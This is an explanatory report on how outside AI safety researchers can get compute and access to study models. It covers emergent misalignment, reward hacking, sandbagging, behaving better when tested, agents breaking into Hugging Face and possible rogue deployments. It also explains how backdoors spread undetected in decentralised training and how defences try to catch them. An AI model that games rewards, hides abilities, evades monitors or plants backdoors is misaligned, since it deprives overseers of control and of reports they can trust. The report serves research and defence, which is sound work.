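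The unfiltered model scored 53% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The two filtered models scored 40% and 41%. After the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones scored 34% to 35%. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect against a user who can look up the missing facts.

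Each run took about 15,600 H100-hours, or five days on 128 chips, which is very close to what the rule of thumb for training predicts. One run would cost about $46,000 at the late-November price. The contract for all the pre-training came to $476,000, about ten times the cost of one run.

The project also used GPUs donated by CoreWeave to develop the filters and Britain's Isambard research cluster to test resistance to tampering. But the pre-training, which needed 128 chips for days at a time, ran under the paid contract.

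Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so many stories about AI behaving badly. The study came from Geodesic Research, a project of the Cambridge nonprofit Meridian. It compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. For two of them, the team added synthetic documents about AI systems, amounting to about 1% of the data. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a good and a bad action to choose from. This table shows how often each model chose the bad action:

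| Training data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the fairer test, because the team had written the added documents about situations like those in the first column. The good examples helped there too, while the bad ones made no difference. The benefit also lasted through further training. After both models received the same fine-tuning and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

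O'Brien and colleagues had suspected that filtering works better against specific knowledge than against general tendencies. The Geodesic results fit that view, since adding good examples reduced bad choices much more than removing discussion of AI did. But choosing an answer in a short scenario is very different from acting well over a long task, which these models are too weak to attempt. The added documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

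Each Geodesic run took about 20,000 H100-hours, worth $59,000. Tice and colleagues saved most of the cost of one run by reusing the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had released. Tice and colleagues thank the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for access to Isambard, and also thank two other supporters. They don't say which runs took place on Isambard-AI, so it may have hosted all the pre-training or only part of the project.

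The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Running all four versions three times would take 240,000 H100-hours, or about $708,000. One of Britain's larger awards would cover that, but a typical NAIRR project's allocation wouldn't.

In a much cheaper variant, the team added the good examples only after pre-training, during another 1 billion tokens of training. After fine-tuning, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the version that had seen good examples throughout. By the rule of thumb, the extra billion tokens take 29 H100-hours, or about $85, not counting the cost of writing the documents and the later fine-tuning. Researchers who start from someone else's pre-trained model can therefore study part of this question without a large compute allocation.

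### Do the findings hold for the strongest models?

AI companies have long argued that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones available. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence. Small models may not show the behavior researchers want to study, and a method for supervising a weak model may fail on a model that can work out how to evade it.

Others think researchers can make much of their progress on smaller models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, compare such models to the animals biologists study to learn about human disease. A smaller model can be useful without matching larger ones in every way, provided the behavior has a similar cause in both. The disagreement is largely about how often this is the case.

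Results from training models on insecure code support the companies' position. Someone who tested only 8-billion-parameter models could easily have concluded that this training was harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein describe an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which larger models appeared less misaligned, although the trend wasn't statistically significant. The trend reversed when they included much larger models. It is unclear at what model size the effect begins, because *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports a sharp change between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also warn that their result may depend on one or two of the largest models.

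Experiments on harmful advice, by contrast, suggest that findings from small models can hold in large ones. Turner and colleagues showed that training on such advice causes misalignment in small models, and Schreiber and Goldstein later confirmed that reckless medical advice does the same in a 671-billion-parameter model. The effect generally grew with model size, so in this case the small-model experiments correctly identified the danger but understated it.

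OpenAI researchers confirmed the original finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law and car repair. They also produced it in o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature in GPT-4o linked to toxic characters. Turning it up made the model misaligned, and turning it down reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

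Outsiders discovered the problem through a public service, but they couldn't have done this follow-up on GPT-4o because they didn't have its weights. OpenAI's work hasn't settled why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different data, models and training methods, so nobody can compare the explanations properly. Outsiders could make a fair comparison on open-weight models for a few dollars a run.

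Results from frontier models don't always carry over to smaller ones. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other situations. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this by training four open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems whose automatic tests had deliberate loopholes.

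When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. When the models had learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat. By the usual parameter counts, 7 and 32 billion, these are the smallest and second largest of the four.

The resulting misalignment was inconsistent. The larger Olmo model's average rate rose clearly, to about 6%. One run of the smaller model reached 12.8%, but a comparison model trained without loopholes had also become more misaligned. The 120-billion-parameter model changed little, so size alone can't explain the results.

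Outsiders might not find a frontier model's problems even if they had its weights. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. This supports the view that some dangers appear only when a capable model works on a realistic task.

Some very large models are public, though people discussing frontier models often treat size and secrecy as the same obstacle. Anyone can download the 671-billion-parameter model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, for instance. Outsiders can use such models to check whether a result from a small model holds at a larger scale. For example, they could repeat Geodesic's billion-token variant on the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. The extra training would take about 290 H100-hours and cost $860, although it would need at least 14 H100s at once for memory.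 Fine-tuning on another 4 billion tokens, roughly as Geodesic did, would add about $3,400.

### What remains out of reach

Controlled pre-training experiments on large models are still far too expensive for most outsiders. By the rule of thumb, one run on the scale of Apertus takes 4.4 million H100-hours and costs about $13 million. Comparing two versions, with three runs of each, would cost $77 million.

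Large-scale reinforcement learning on long agent tasks is also difficult. In these tasks, a model might spend hours using software tools to fix a program or research a question. Suppose a researcher wants to train a trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion parameters per token. The run has 2,000 updates, each based on 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens, for a total of 200 billion tokens.

Updating the model on those tokens would take about 27,000 H100-hours, and generating them would take another 36,000, assuming again that generation needs four times as many hours as training for the same amount of arithmetic. One run would cost about $180,000, and a six-run comparison about $1.1 million. The real cost could easily be several times higher, because long texts slow the chips down and agents spend time waiting for their tools. A company might also use far more attempts. If its reinforcement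 learning took as much computation as pre-training GPT-4, a single run would cost at least $41 million.

Training could also be slow. At 50 tokens a second, one 100,000-token attempt takes 33 minutes. If every update had to wait for a new set of attempts, 2,000 updates would take 46 days, however many chips the researcher had. Asynchronous training would shorten this. LoRA would reduce the memory needed for updates, but the model would still have to generate every attempt.

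Even with enough chips, an outside researcher couldn't repeat a company's experiment exactly. Golechha and colleagues didn't have Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training tasks, so they couldn't tell whether their weaker results came from the models, the tasks or the training method.

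## Can outsiders evaluate the newest models without a laboratory's help?

A researcher who can't repeat a company's training run can still test the finished model by giving it tasks, recording what it does and counting the failures. If the model has been released, the researcher needs only an account and some money. But an ordinary account shows only how the model behaves for customers, and some of the most important safety questions are about what it could do without its safeguards, or what it did inside the company before release.

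### Four levels of access

| Access | What the researcher can do | Safety questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on one's own machines | Run, inspect and retrain the model, and remove its safeguards | What is the worst this model can do, and what causes its behavior? |
| Paid interface to a company model | Send requests and read the answers | Does the released product deceive users, help with harmful requests or misbehave during a task? |
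| Special access to a company model | Test it with safeguards off, or read its hidden reasoning | How dangerous are its abilities, and does it hide them? |
| Access to unreleased models | Test models during training or internal use | Do dangers arise before release, and would the company notice? |

Refusals limit what outsiders can learn about a model through a paid interface. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, its safeguards worked on that request, but it may still be able to carry out the attack. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company let groups testing for cyber and biological risks use models both with and without safeguards. It let several other groups read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This reasoning can reveal when a model is deliberately doing badly on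 a test, which is called sandbagging.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away, preferably on isolated machines, and read all of its reasoning without asking the company that made it. Researchers can rent or share a server if the model is too big for their own hardware. They can also repeat a test years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it serves through its own interface.

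Compute can still be an obstacle. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside assessors to review this work instead of repeating it, because few groups outside the major companies had the necessary infrastructure and expertise. After the release, anyone with enough chips and skill could try to repeat the work. Pooled compute could make such independent checks much more common.

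### What an evaluation costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project led from Princeton University, ran AI agents about 21,700 times on tasks such as programming and web browsing. This cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run, which many university groups could afford.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, reaching the leaderboard's 2025 scores a year later would have cost about $3,000. But people who evaluate the newest models need the most capable model, which usually costs more than an older one, and tasks hard enough to challenge it.

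Longer tasks can easily cancel out the savings. At each step, an agent reads the record of the task so far, takes an action, and adds the result to the record. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 420,000 tokens over a 20-step task and 40 million over a 200-step task, almost 100 times as many for ten times the steps. The bill grows more slowly than this because companies charge less for text the model has recently processed and many agents shorten their records, but it still grows faster than the length of the task.

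Rental prices give a rough cost for long tasks in late 2026. The eight-H200 server that holds a trillion-parameter model rents for $55 an hour. If each attempt's record takes about 6 of the server's 128 spare gigabytes, the server can handle 20 attempts at once, and an eight-hour attempt costs $22, which is 12 times the leaderboard's average. The estimate depends heavily on how many attempts fit on the server, and it excludes the cost of the computers the agents work on.

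Rare failures require many attempts. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each attempt, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Catching a failure that occurs with probability p per attempt takes roughly 3/p attempts, so a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 to catch. Those attempts would cost $5,500 at $1.84 each, or $66,000 at $22 each. One server would need 50 days to run the eight-hour attempts, while ten servers would need five. A pool could divide this job easily, but the job would use 9,600 H200-hours, well over twice the estimated average NAIRR award.

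Staff often cost more than compute. Someone has to design the tasks, check that the software works and read the suspicious transcripts. Apollo Research, which tested the deception probes on Llama, has assigned six people to one assessment for four months. If each costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, their time comes to $400,000. Free compute would barely change the budget for a project like that.

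### Credits, terms of service and bans

Companies give some researchers credits to spend on their models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered up to $1,000. That would buy about 540 runs at the leaderboard's average cost, which gives a 42% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs on average. Credits of this size can fund a pilot study or a short set of questions, but not a thorough search for rare behavior.

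Researchers may also win access but lack institutional permission to use it for the intended research. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) calls this the authorization gap and examines the public documents of ten access programs, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's credits and the NAIRR pilot. Nine had clear eligibility rules, and five accepted only certain types of institution. Six didn't specify how long access would last, and seven published nothing about whether recipients used their awards or what they achieved.

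Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements in the applications but found only three across the ten programs. In Lavinda's own case, the trouble came after a company had awarded a 25-seat workspace for a research team. The university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked for permission to use the workspace with public scientific information and received an automated ticket, but no substantive reply had arrived eighteen days later or by the time the paper came out.

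One request at one university can't show how common such delays are, and Lavinda was both the researcher and the applicant. But few requests would be as harmless as this one. A safety researcher who wants to collect instructions for cyberattacks, or have students try to break a model's safeguards, would probably face more questions. Lavinda suggests that programs track how many recipients start using their awards and how long it takes. Safety funders could do this cheaply, and it would also be a good way to judge a compute pool.

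Terms of service can also obstruct outside testing. Companies commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, which many safety tests attempt. They also restrict the use of a model's output to train competing models, and a researcher may be unsure whether a small experimental model counts. A company's software can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals, so it may suspend both. In 2023 Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the artist Reid Southen, who was investigating whether its model reproduced images from films. Southen was studying copyright, but a safety researcher could also lose an account halfway through an experiment.

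*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting a university or other trusted body vouch for them and by offering a fair appeal. The second promise matters more for everyday research because researchers are much more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

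Criminals could pose as researchers to get the protection of a safe harbor. Checking people before they start would reduce that risk, but it would bring back the problem of deciding who counts as a researcher, and people without an institution would probably do worst. A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors or other companies. Even so, a safe harbor would place little burden on companies and would help people who can already afford the tests.

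Special access comes with stricter terms. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing and to keep the output of unreleased models confidential. OpenAI has approved several critical or technically detailed reports, and its payments to testers don't depend on their results. But a tester who needs the company's approval to publish isn't independent in the sense used here.

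### Assessors inside the companies

In 2026 the leading companies began to give a few outsiders much more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the final model isn't enough. A model can do harm during training or internal use, and the danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring. Models may also recognize a test and behave better than usual. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught this attack because the problem arose much earlier.

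Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, test their best internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it hard to shut down. Pooled compute could not have produced this finding, because it depended on private information about how the companies used and monitored their agents.

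The report didn't need the companies' approval, but they could redact their own information or leave the project without anyone being told. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. This dependence is a serious weakness that more funding wouldn't remove.

Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had received "employee-like access" so that it could give outsiders evidence that Anthropic wouldn't publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto the six-member team's findings. Anthropic can still remove information, a power that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes as covering certain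 sensitive findings.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews with employees. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

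Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust, but the access did lead METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything. Anthropic removed nothing, though the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Deeper access gives assessors better evidence, but it also shows them more information that the company wants to keep secret.

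OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wanted time to fix any problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the agreements, quotes many of their terms.

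| Assessor | What it studies at OpenAI | Particular limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only the selected run at first |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
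| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

The agreements protect the assessors in some ways. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo Research's reports just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to list which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted report. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers the compute.

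But the access is much narrower than Altman promised. Transluce, which has six weeks, says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

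Even a well-funded evaluator such as METR needs a laboratory's permission to see an internal model. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. At the late-November price, that would rent 24 million H100-hours, more than it took to train GPT-4. With permission, METR may need very little compute. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

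### The models that companies keep to themselves

The need for permission matters most when a company keeps a strong model for its own use. OpenAI has at least one model that it uses only internally, according to Transluce, and outsiders can test it only on OpenAI's terms.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much stronger unreleased models are than public ones, but Anthropic has published some evidence. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz) discusses Model 2, an unreleased system described in the company's August 2026 report. Model 2 scored 62.8% on an internal test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organizations. The higher score may simply mean that Model 2 was specialized for that work. But if the most dangerous models never leave the company, outsiders won't be able to test them on any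 cluster or research cloud, however large.

The best counterargument is that outsiders don't need the newest models, because open-weight ones soon catch up. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek put its new V4 model three to six months behind the leaders. Researchers could download such a model, remove its safeguards and look for dangerous behavior without anyone's permission. If they found any, they could warn the public and test remedies in time to use them on later models. Their results would also apply directly to the open-weight model itself, which criminals can download too.

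This is a good argument for studying general problems. If training on bad advice makes many different models malicious, researchers don't need a particular company's model to discover it. The argument is weaker for judging whether one company's system is safe now. Models with similar test scores can behave differently because their developers trained them differently, and researchers can't learn whether OpenAI's monitoring works by studying an open-weight model.

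DeepSeek compared its model with public ones, so the delay is longer when measured from a model's first use inside a company. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, and an open-weight model matches it three to six months after release, outsiders can start testing six to nine months after the company did. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, so nine months may bring as much progress as 18 months used to. Any harm the model did inside the company would have happened before the outside tests began.

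Slow access to compute adds to the delay. A standard NAIRR application can take over three months from submission to a working account, which could push the start of testing past a year. A pool could shorten this part of the delay by keeping a few large servers free and admitting safety researchers within days. They could then begin testing a new open-weight model almost as soon as it came out.

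## How can work done on untrusted machines be checked?

A pool that lets safety researchers start testing a new model within days is useful only if they can rely on its results. Researchers on a university cluster run their own software and can see what it does, but in an open network they receive a file from a stranger's machine and have to work out whether the stranger did the job.

### What a participant could do wrong

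The mildest problem is free riding. In a network that pays for updates, a participant might copy someone else's update, or register twice and submit the same update under both names. This wastes money, and the model learns from less data than the researchers think. It usually weakens a training experiment without ruining it, unless one side of a comparison loses much more data than the other.

A participant who generates answers could save money by running a smaller model than promised, or the same model with less precise weights. This would invalidate an evaluation, because the failure counts would be for a different model from the one it was meant to test.

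A participant could also corrupt a shared model. Damage to the model's general performance shows up quickly, but a backdoor is much harder to notice, because this hidden behavior appears only when a prompt contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an unusual word. Backdoors are especially harmful to safety research because researchers looking for hidden misbehavior could mistake the attacker's work for an effect of their own training data.

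Finally, a participant could copy confidential data or weights. The current results would still be valid, but leaked test questions can end up in the training data of later models and spoil future tests. A leaked model that researchers had deliberately made dangerous could do more direct harm.

BOINC's remedy of doing every job twice catches some of these problems, but newer systems use cheaper checks.

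### Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet to choose which updates went into Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had introduced it for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A computer called a validator applies peer p's update, Δₚ, to the current weights, θ, and measures how the loss changes on a sample of text, D:

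LossScoreₚ(D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔₚ, D)

L is the loss, and β shrinks the update, which makes the scores less noisy. A positive score means the update improved the model.

To catch free riders, the system assigns each peer its own share of the training text. An update from a peer that trained on its share should help more on that text than on other text. The validator keeps a running average of this comparison:

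μₚ ← γμₚ + (1 − γ) × sign[LossScoreₚ(assigned) − LossScoreₚ(random)]

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text than on random text and −1 if it helped less, and γ sets how slowly the average changes. An honest peer's average rises above zero, but a copier's stays near zero because a copied update helps no more on the copier's assigned text than on random text.

Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank peers. OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, turns these rankings into a rating for each peer, which the validator multiplies by μₚ to get the peer's final score. The validator also runs quick checks for late updates, wrong formats and outdated weights. In the 2025 version, each failed check reduced μₚ by a quarter, so eight failures in a row removed 90% of it. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled the updates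 relative to their median size so that one very large update couldn't dominate the average.

Gauntlet needs a validator that can hold the whole model. Scoring takes little compute because the validator scores only some peers each round, but this also lets untested updates into the model. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator scored 5 peers per round while 15 updates were added to the model, so at least 10 went in without a loss test that round. Scaling limits the size of a bad update but not its direction, and Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the system might not detect a malicious peer, or might detect one only after its update had done damage.

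Gauntlet also poses a problem for controlled experiments, even if every participant means well, because it rewards peers for improving the model, not for following instructions. Participants in the 1.2-billion-parameter run could adapt the training script, and the organizers couldn't measure exactly how much data each peer had used. That freedom is useful when the goal is the best possible model. But O'Brien and colleagues, for example, removed text about biological weapons before training, and in an experiment like theirs, a peer who put some of that text back would ruin the result and might earn a higher score.

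### Why a backdoor can leave the loss unchanged

If a trigger appears in a fraction q of the test texts and the backdoor raises the loss on those texts by d, the average loss rises by q × d. For a trigger that appears in one text in a million, with d = 5, the average rises by 0.000005, which is far too little to notice. If no text in the sample contains the trigger, this increase is zero. The attacker can also do some honest training to lower the loss and get a good score. Testing more text helps little, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

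*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a backdoor can spread. The team, mostly from the Swiss university EPFL, simulated 16 participants fine-tuning a model with LoRA. In each round, every participant trained a correction to the model, called an adapter, on its own data, exchanged it with three neighbors, and averaged the results. One attacker's adapter made the model refuse any request containing a trigger word.

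The honest nodes never trained on poisoned data, but the backdoor still spread because they absorbed part of it and passed it on. By the last of 24 rounds, the trigger caused refusals 78% of the time at the worst-affected honest node, averaged over three repeats, compared with 5% without an attacker. The refusal rate looked almost normal for the first twelve rounds, so a test halfway through would probably have missed the backdoor.

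The experiment also confirmed that loss was a poor warning sign. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the trigger worked 48% to 63% of the time on average among the attacker's neighbors, yet the final loss differed by at most 0.011 from that of a network without the attacker. In two of the four combinations, the network with the backdoor had the lower loss. Biswas and colleagues didn't test Gauntlet, but a score based on ordinary text would have given very little sign of the backdoor.

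An attacker who holds only part of a model can do similar damage. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, split a billion-parameter model into four stages, as Agora does on a larger scale, and gave an attacker control of one middle stage. When the prompt contained the attacker's trigger, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 80% to 6%, while the loss barely changed. After further safety training, the trigger still worked on about 60% of the requests.

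### Testing how an update behaves

Biswas and colleagues also developed a defense, CHORUS, which tests how each adapter behaves before a node averages it in. The first test shows the adapter an example refusal and counts how often the adapter copies it. Backdoored adapters copy it much more often than clean ones, even when the tester uses a different trigger word. Each node that received the adapter flags it if it refuses on more than 25% of the prompts, and the nodes decide by majority vote.

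The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorized. The nodes collect phrases the adapter tends to produce, then measure how much more likely each phrase y becomes when the prompt includes it as an example:

Δ(θ, y) = average of [log P(y with the example) − log P(y without it)] ÷ length of y

An adapter that hasn't memorized the phrase changes a lot, while a backdoored one changes very little because it was already likely to produce the phrase. Each node divides the sender's Δ by its own and rejects the adapter if the ratio is below 0.1. Attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024 in the experiments. Most honest nodes' ratios were near 1, but the lowest was 0.110, so the threshold could reject an honest node's adapter if its ratio were only slightly lower.

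Together, the tests caught the attacker's adapter every time and cut the trigger's average success rate among the attacker's neighbors to at most 2.2%. They also wrongly rejected up to 4.7% of honest adapters. The main drawback is that training with CHORUS took 3.0 to 4.1 times as long.

CHORUS assumes that most of each node's neighbors are honest. The team tested up to three attackers but placed them so that no honest node had more than one as a neighbor. If three attackers were placed at random among the 16 nodes, on average about one honest node would have two attackers among its three neighbors, and the guarantee would fail for that node. In an open network, one person might also join under several names.

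CHORUS's tests also check only for backdoors that cause refusals, so none is designed to find the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues studied, which makes a model answer harmful requests. Safety researchers would need a new test for each kind of hidden behavior that worried them, and they couldn't be sure they had thought of every kind.

### Deciding who can join

An organizer can also screen participants before they start. In Agora, a service called the Authorizer does this with up to four checks, which Avraham and colleagues describe:

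- The machine has enough memory and a fast enough connection for its task.
- It runs an unmodified copy of Agora's software.
- The other machines can reach it.
- Its operator has logged in with an identity that the organizer can ban.

The Authorizer then issues a short-lived credential that links the machine's identity to a public key. When two machines connect, each checks the Authorizer's signature on the other's credential. Each must also prove that it holds the matching private key, so a copied credential is useless by itself. The machines can do this without contacting the Authorizer. The organizer can remove a participant by not renewing its credential.

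These checks don't slow training much, although new participants may have to queue. They require everyone to trust the company that runs the Authorizer. Their main weakness is that a participant can pass every check at the start and misbehave later. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that after entry, the operator has no privileged way to confirm that a machine is doing its work and has to rely on what the machines report.

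### Checking which model wrote an answer

INTELLECT-2 avoided some of these problems because Prime Intellect updated the model only on trusted machines. The company still had to check that the attempts outsiders generated came from the right model. It did this with TOPLOC (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025), a method its own researchers had developed (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, *TOPLOC*, 2025).

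While a machine generates text, it records the 128 largest values in the model's final activations every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte proof. A trusted machine later runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating because the checker has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. Creating the proofs slowed the generating machines by about 1%.

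TOPLOC made no errors in the main tests by Ong and colleagues. It detected even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, which caused mismatches in at least 67 of the 128 values, above the limit of 38.

Prime Intellect saved more compute by checking a random sample of the work. If a project checks 5% of batches, someone who fakes 100 batches has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, but someone who fakes only one has a 95% chance. Letting one faked batch through is acceptable when researchers want an average score. It is riskier when they are looking for a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts, since one missing transcript could change the conclusion.

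TOPLOC also may not reliably tell 8-bit calculations from 16-bit ones, and it can miss slight changes to a prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. This is a serious limitation for a study that compares many fine-tuned versions of one model, because a participant could run the wrong version and still pass. A participant could also generate the text with a model that needs less compute and use the right model only to produce the proof. To detect this, Jaghouar and colleagues added a check of how likely the right model was to choose each token. They also assigned each machine its problems so that participants couldn't pick easy ones.

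None of these checks seems to prevent a participant from generating several answers and submitting only the best-behaved one, because each answer would have a genuine proof. *DiFR* (2025) describes a newer method that offers a way around this. If the model always chooses its most likely token, the participant has only one correct answer to submit, and a trusted copy of the model can check it by replaying it. The method detects a model running at 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, without adding work for the machine that generated them. Researchers who need varied answers would have to fix the random numbers in advance.

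Other options are weaker or require far more computation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, found only one method that customers can use without the provider's help. This method compares samples from the service with samples from the original weights, and it typically detected a change about 77% of the time. Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a calculation was correct, but Ong and colleagues calculate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days.

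A correct answer can also harm the model that learns from it. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested reinforcement learning in which a quarter of the participants were malicious. The reward depended only on the format and the final answer, so it didn't penalize unwanted text in the reasoning. Within 50 rounds of training, up to 100% of the answers from honest participants' models contained the attackers' text. Two filters stopped almost all the attacks. One checked whether the model was likely to have written the answer, and the other used a second model to judge it. Neither stopped attacks that made correct answers needlessly long.

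### Keeping data and weights private

None of these checks stops participants from reading what is on their own machines. Every Covenant-72B peer held the full weights, and so did the machines that generated attempts for INTELLECT-2. This access doesn't matter for a model the organizers plan to publish, but it rules out work on a model that researchers have deliberately made dangerous.

Some data-center chips offer a trusted execution environment, which uses encryption to stop a machine's owner from reading or altering the data and weights a program is using. In a process called attestation, the hardware also signs a record of the software it loaded, which a researcher can verify remotely before sending anything confidential. Attestation could provide much of the checking that the Authorizer doesn't do after participants join, but it can't show whether a participant has supplied misleading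 training data.

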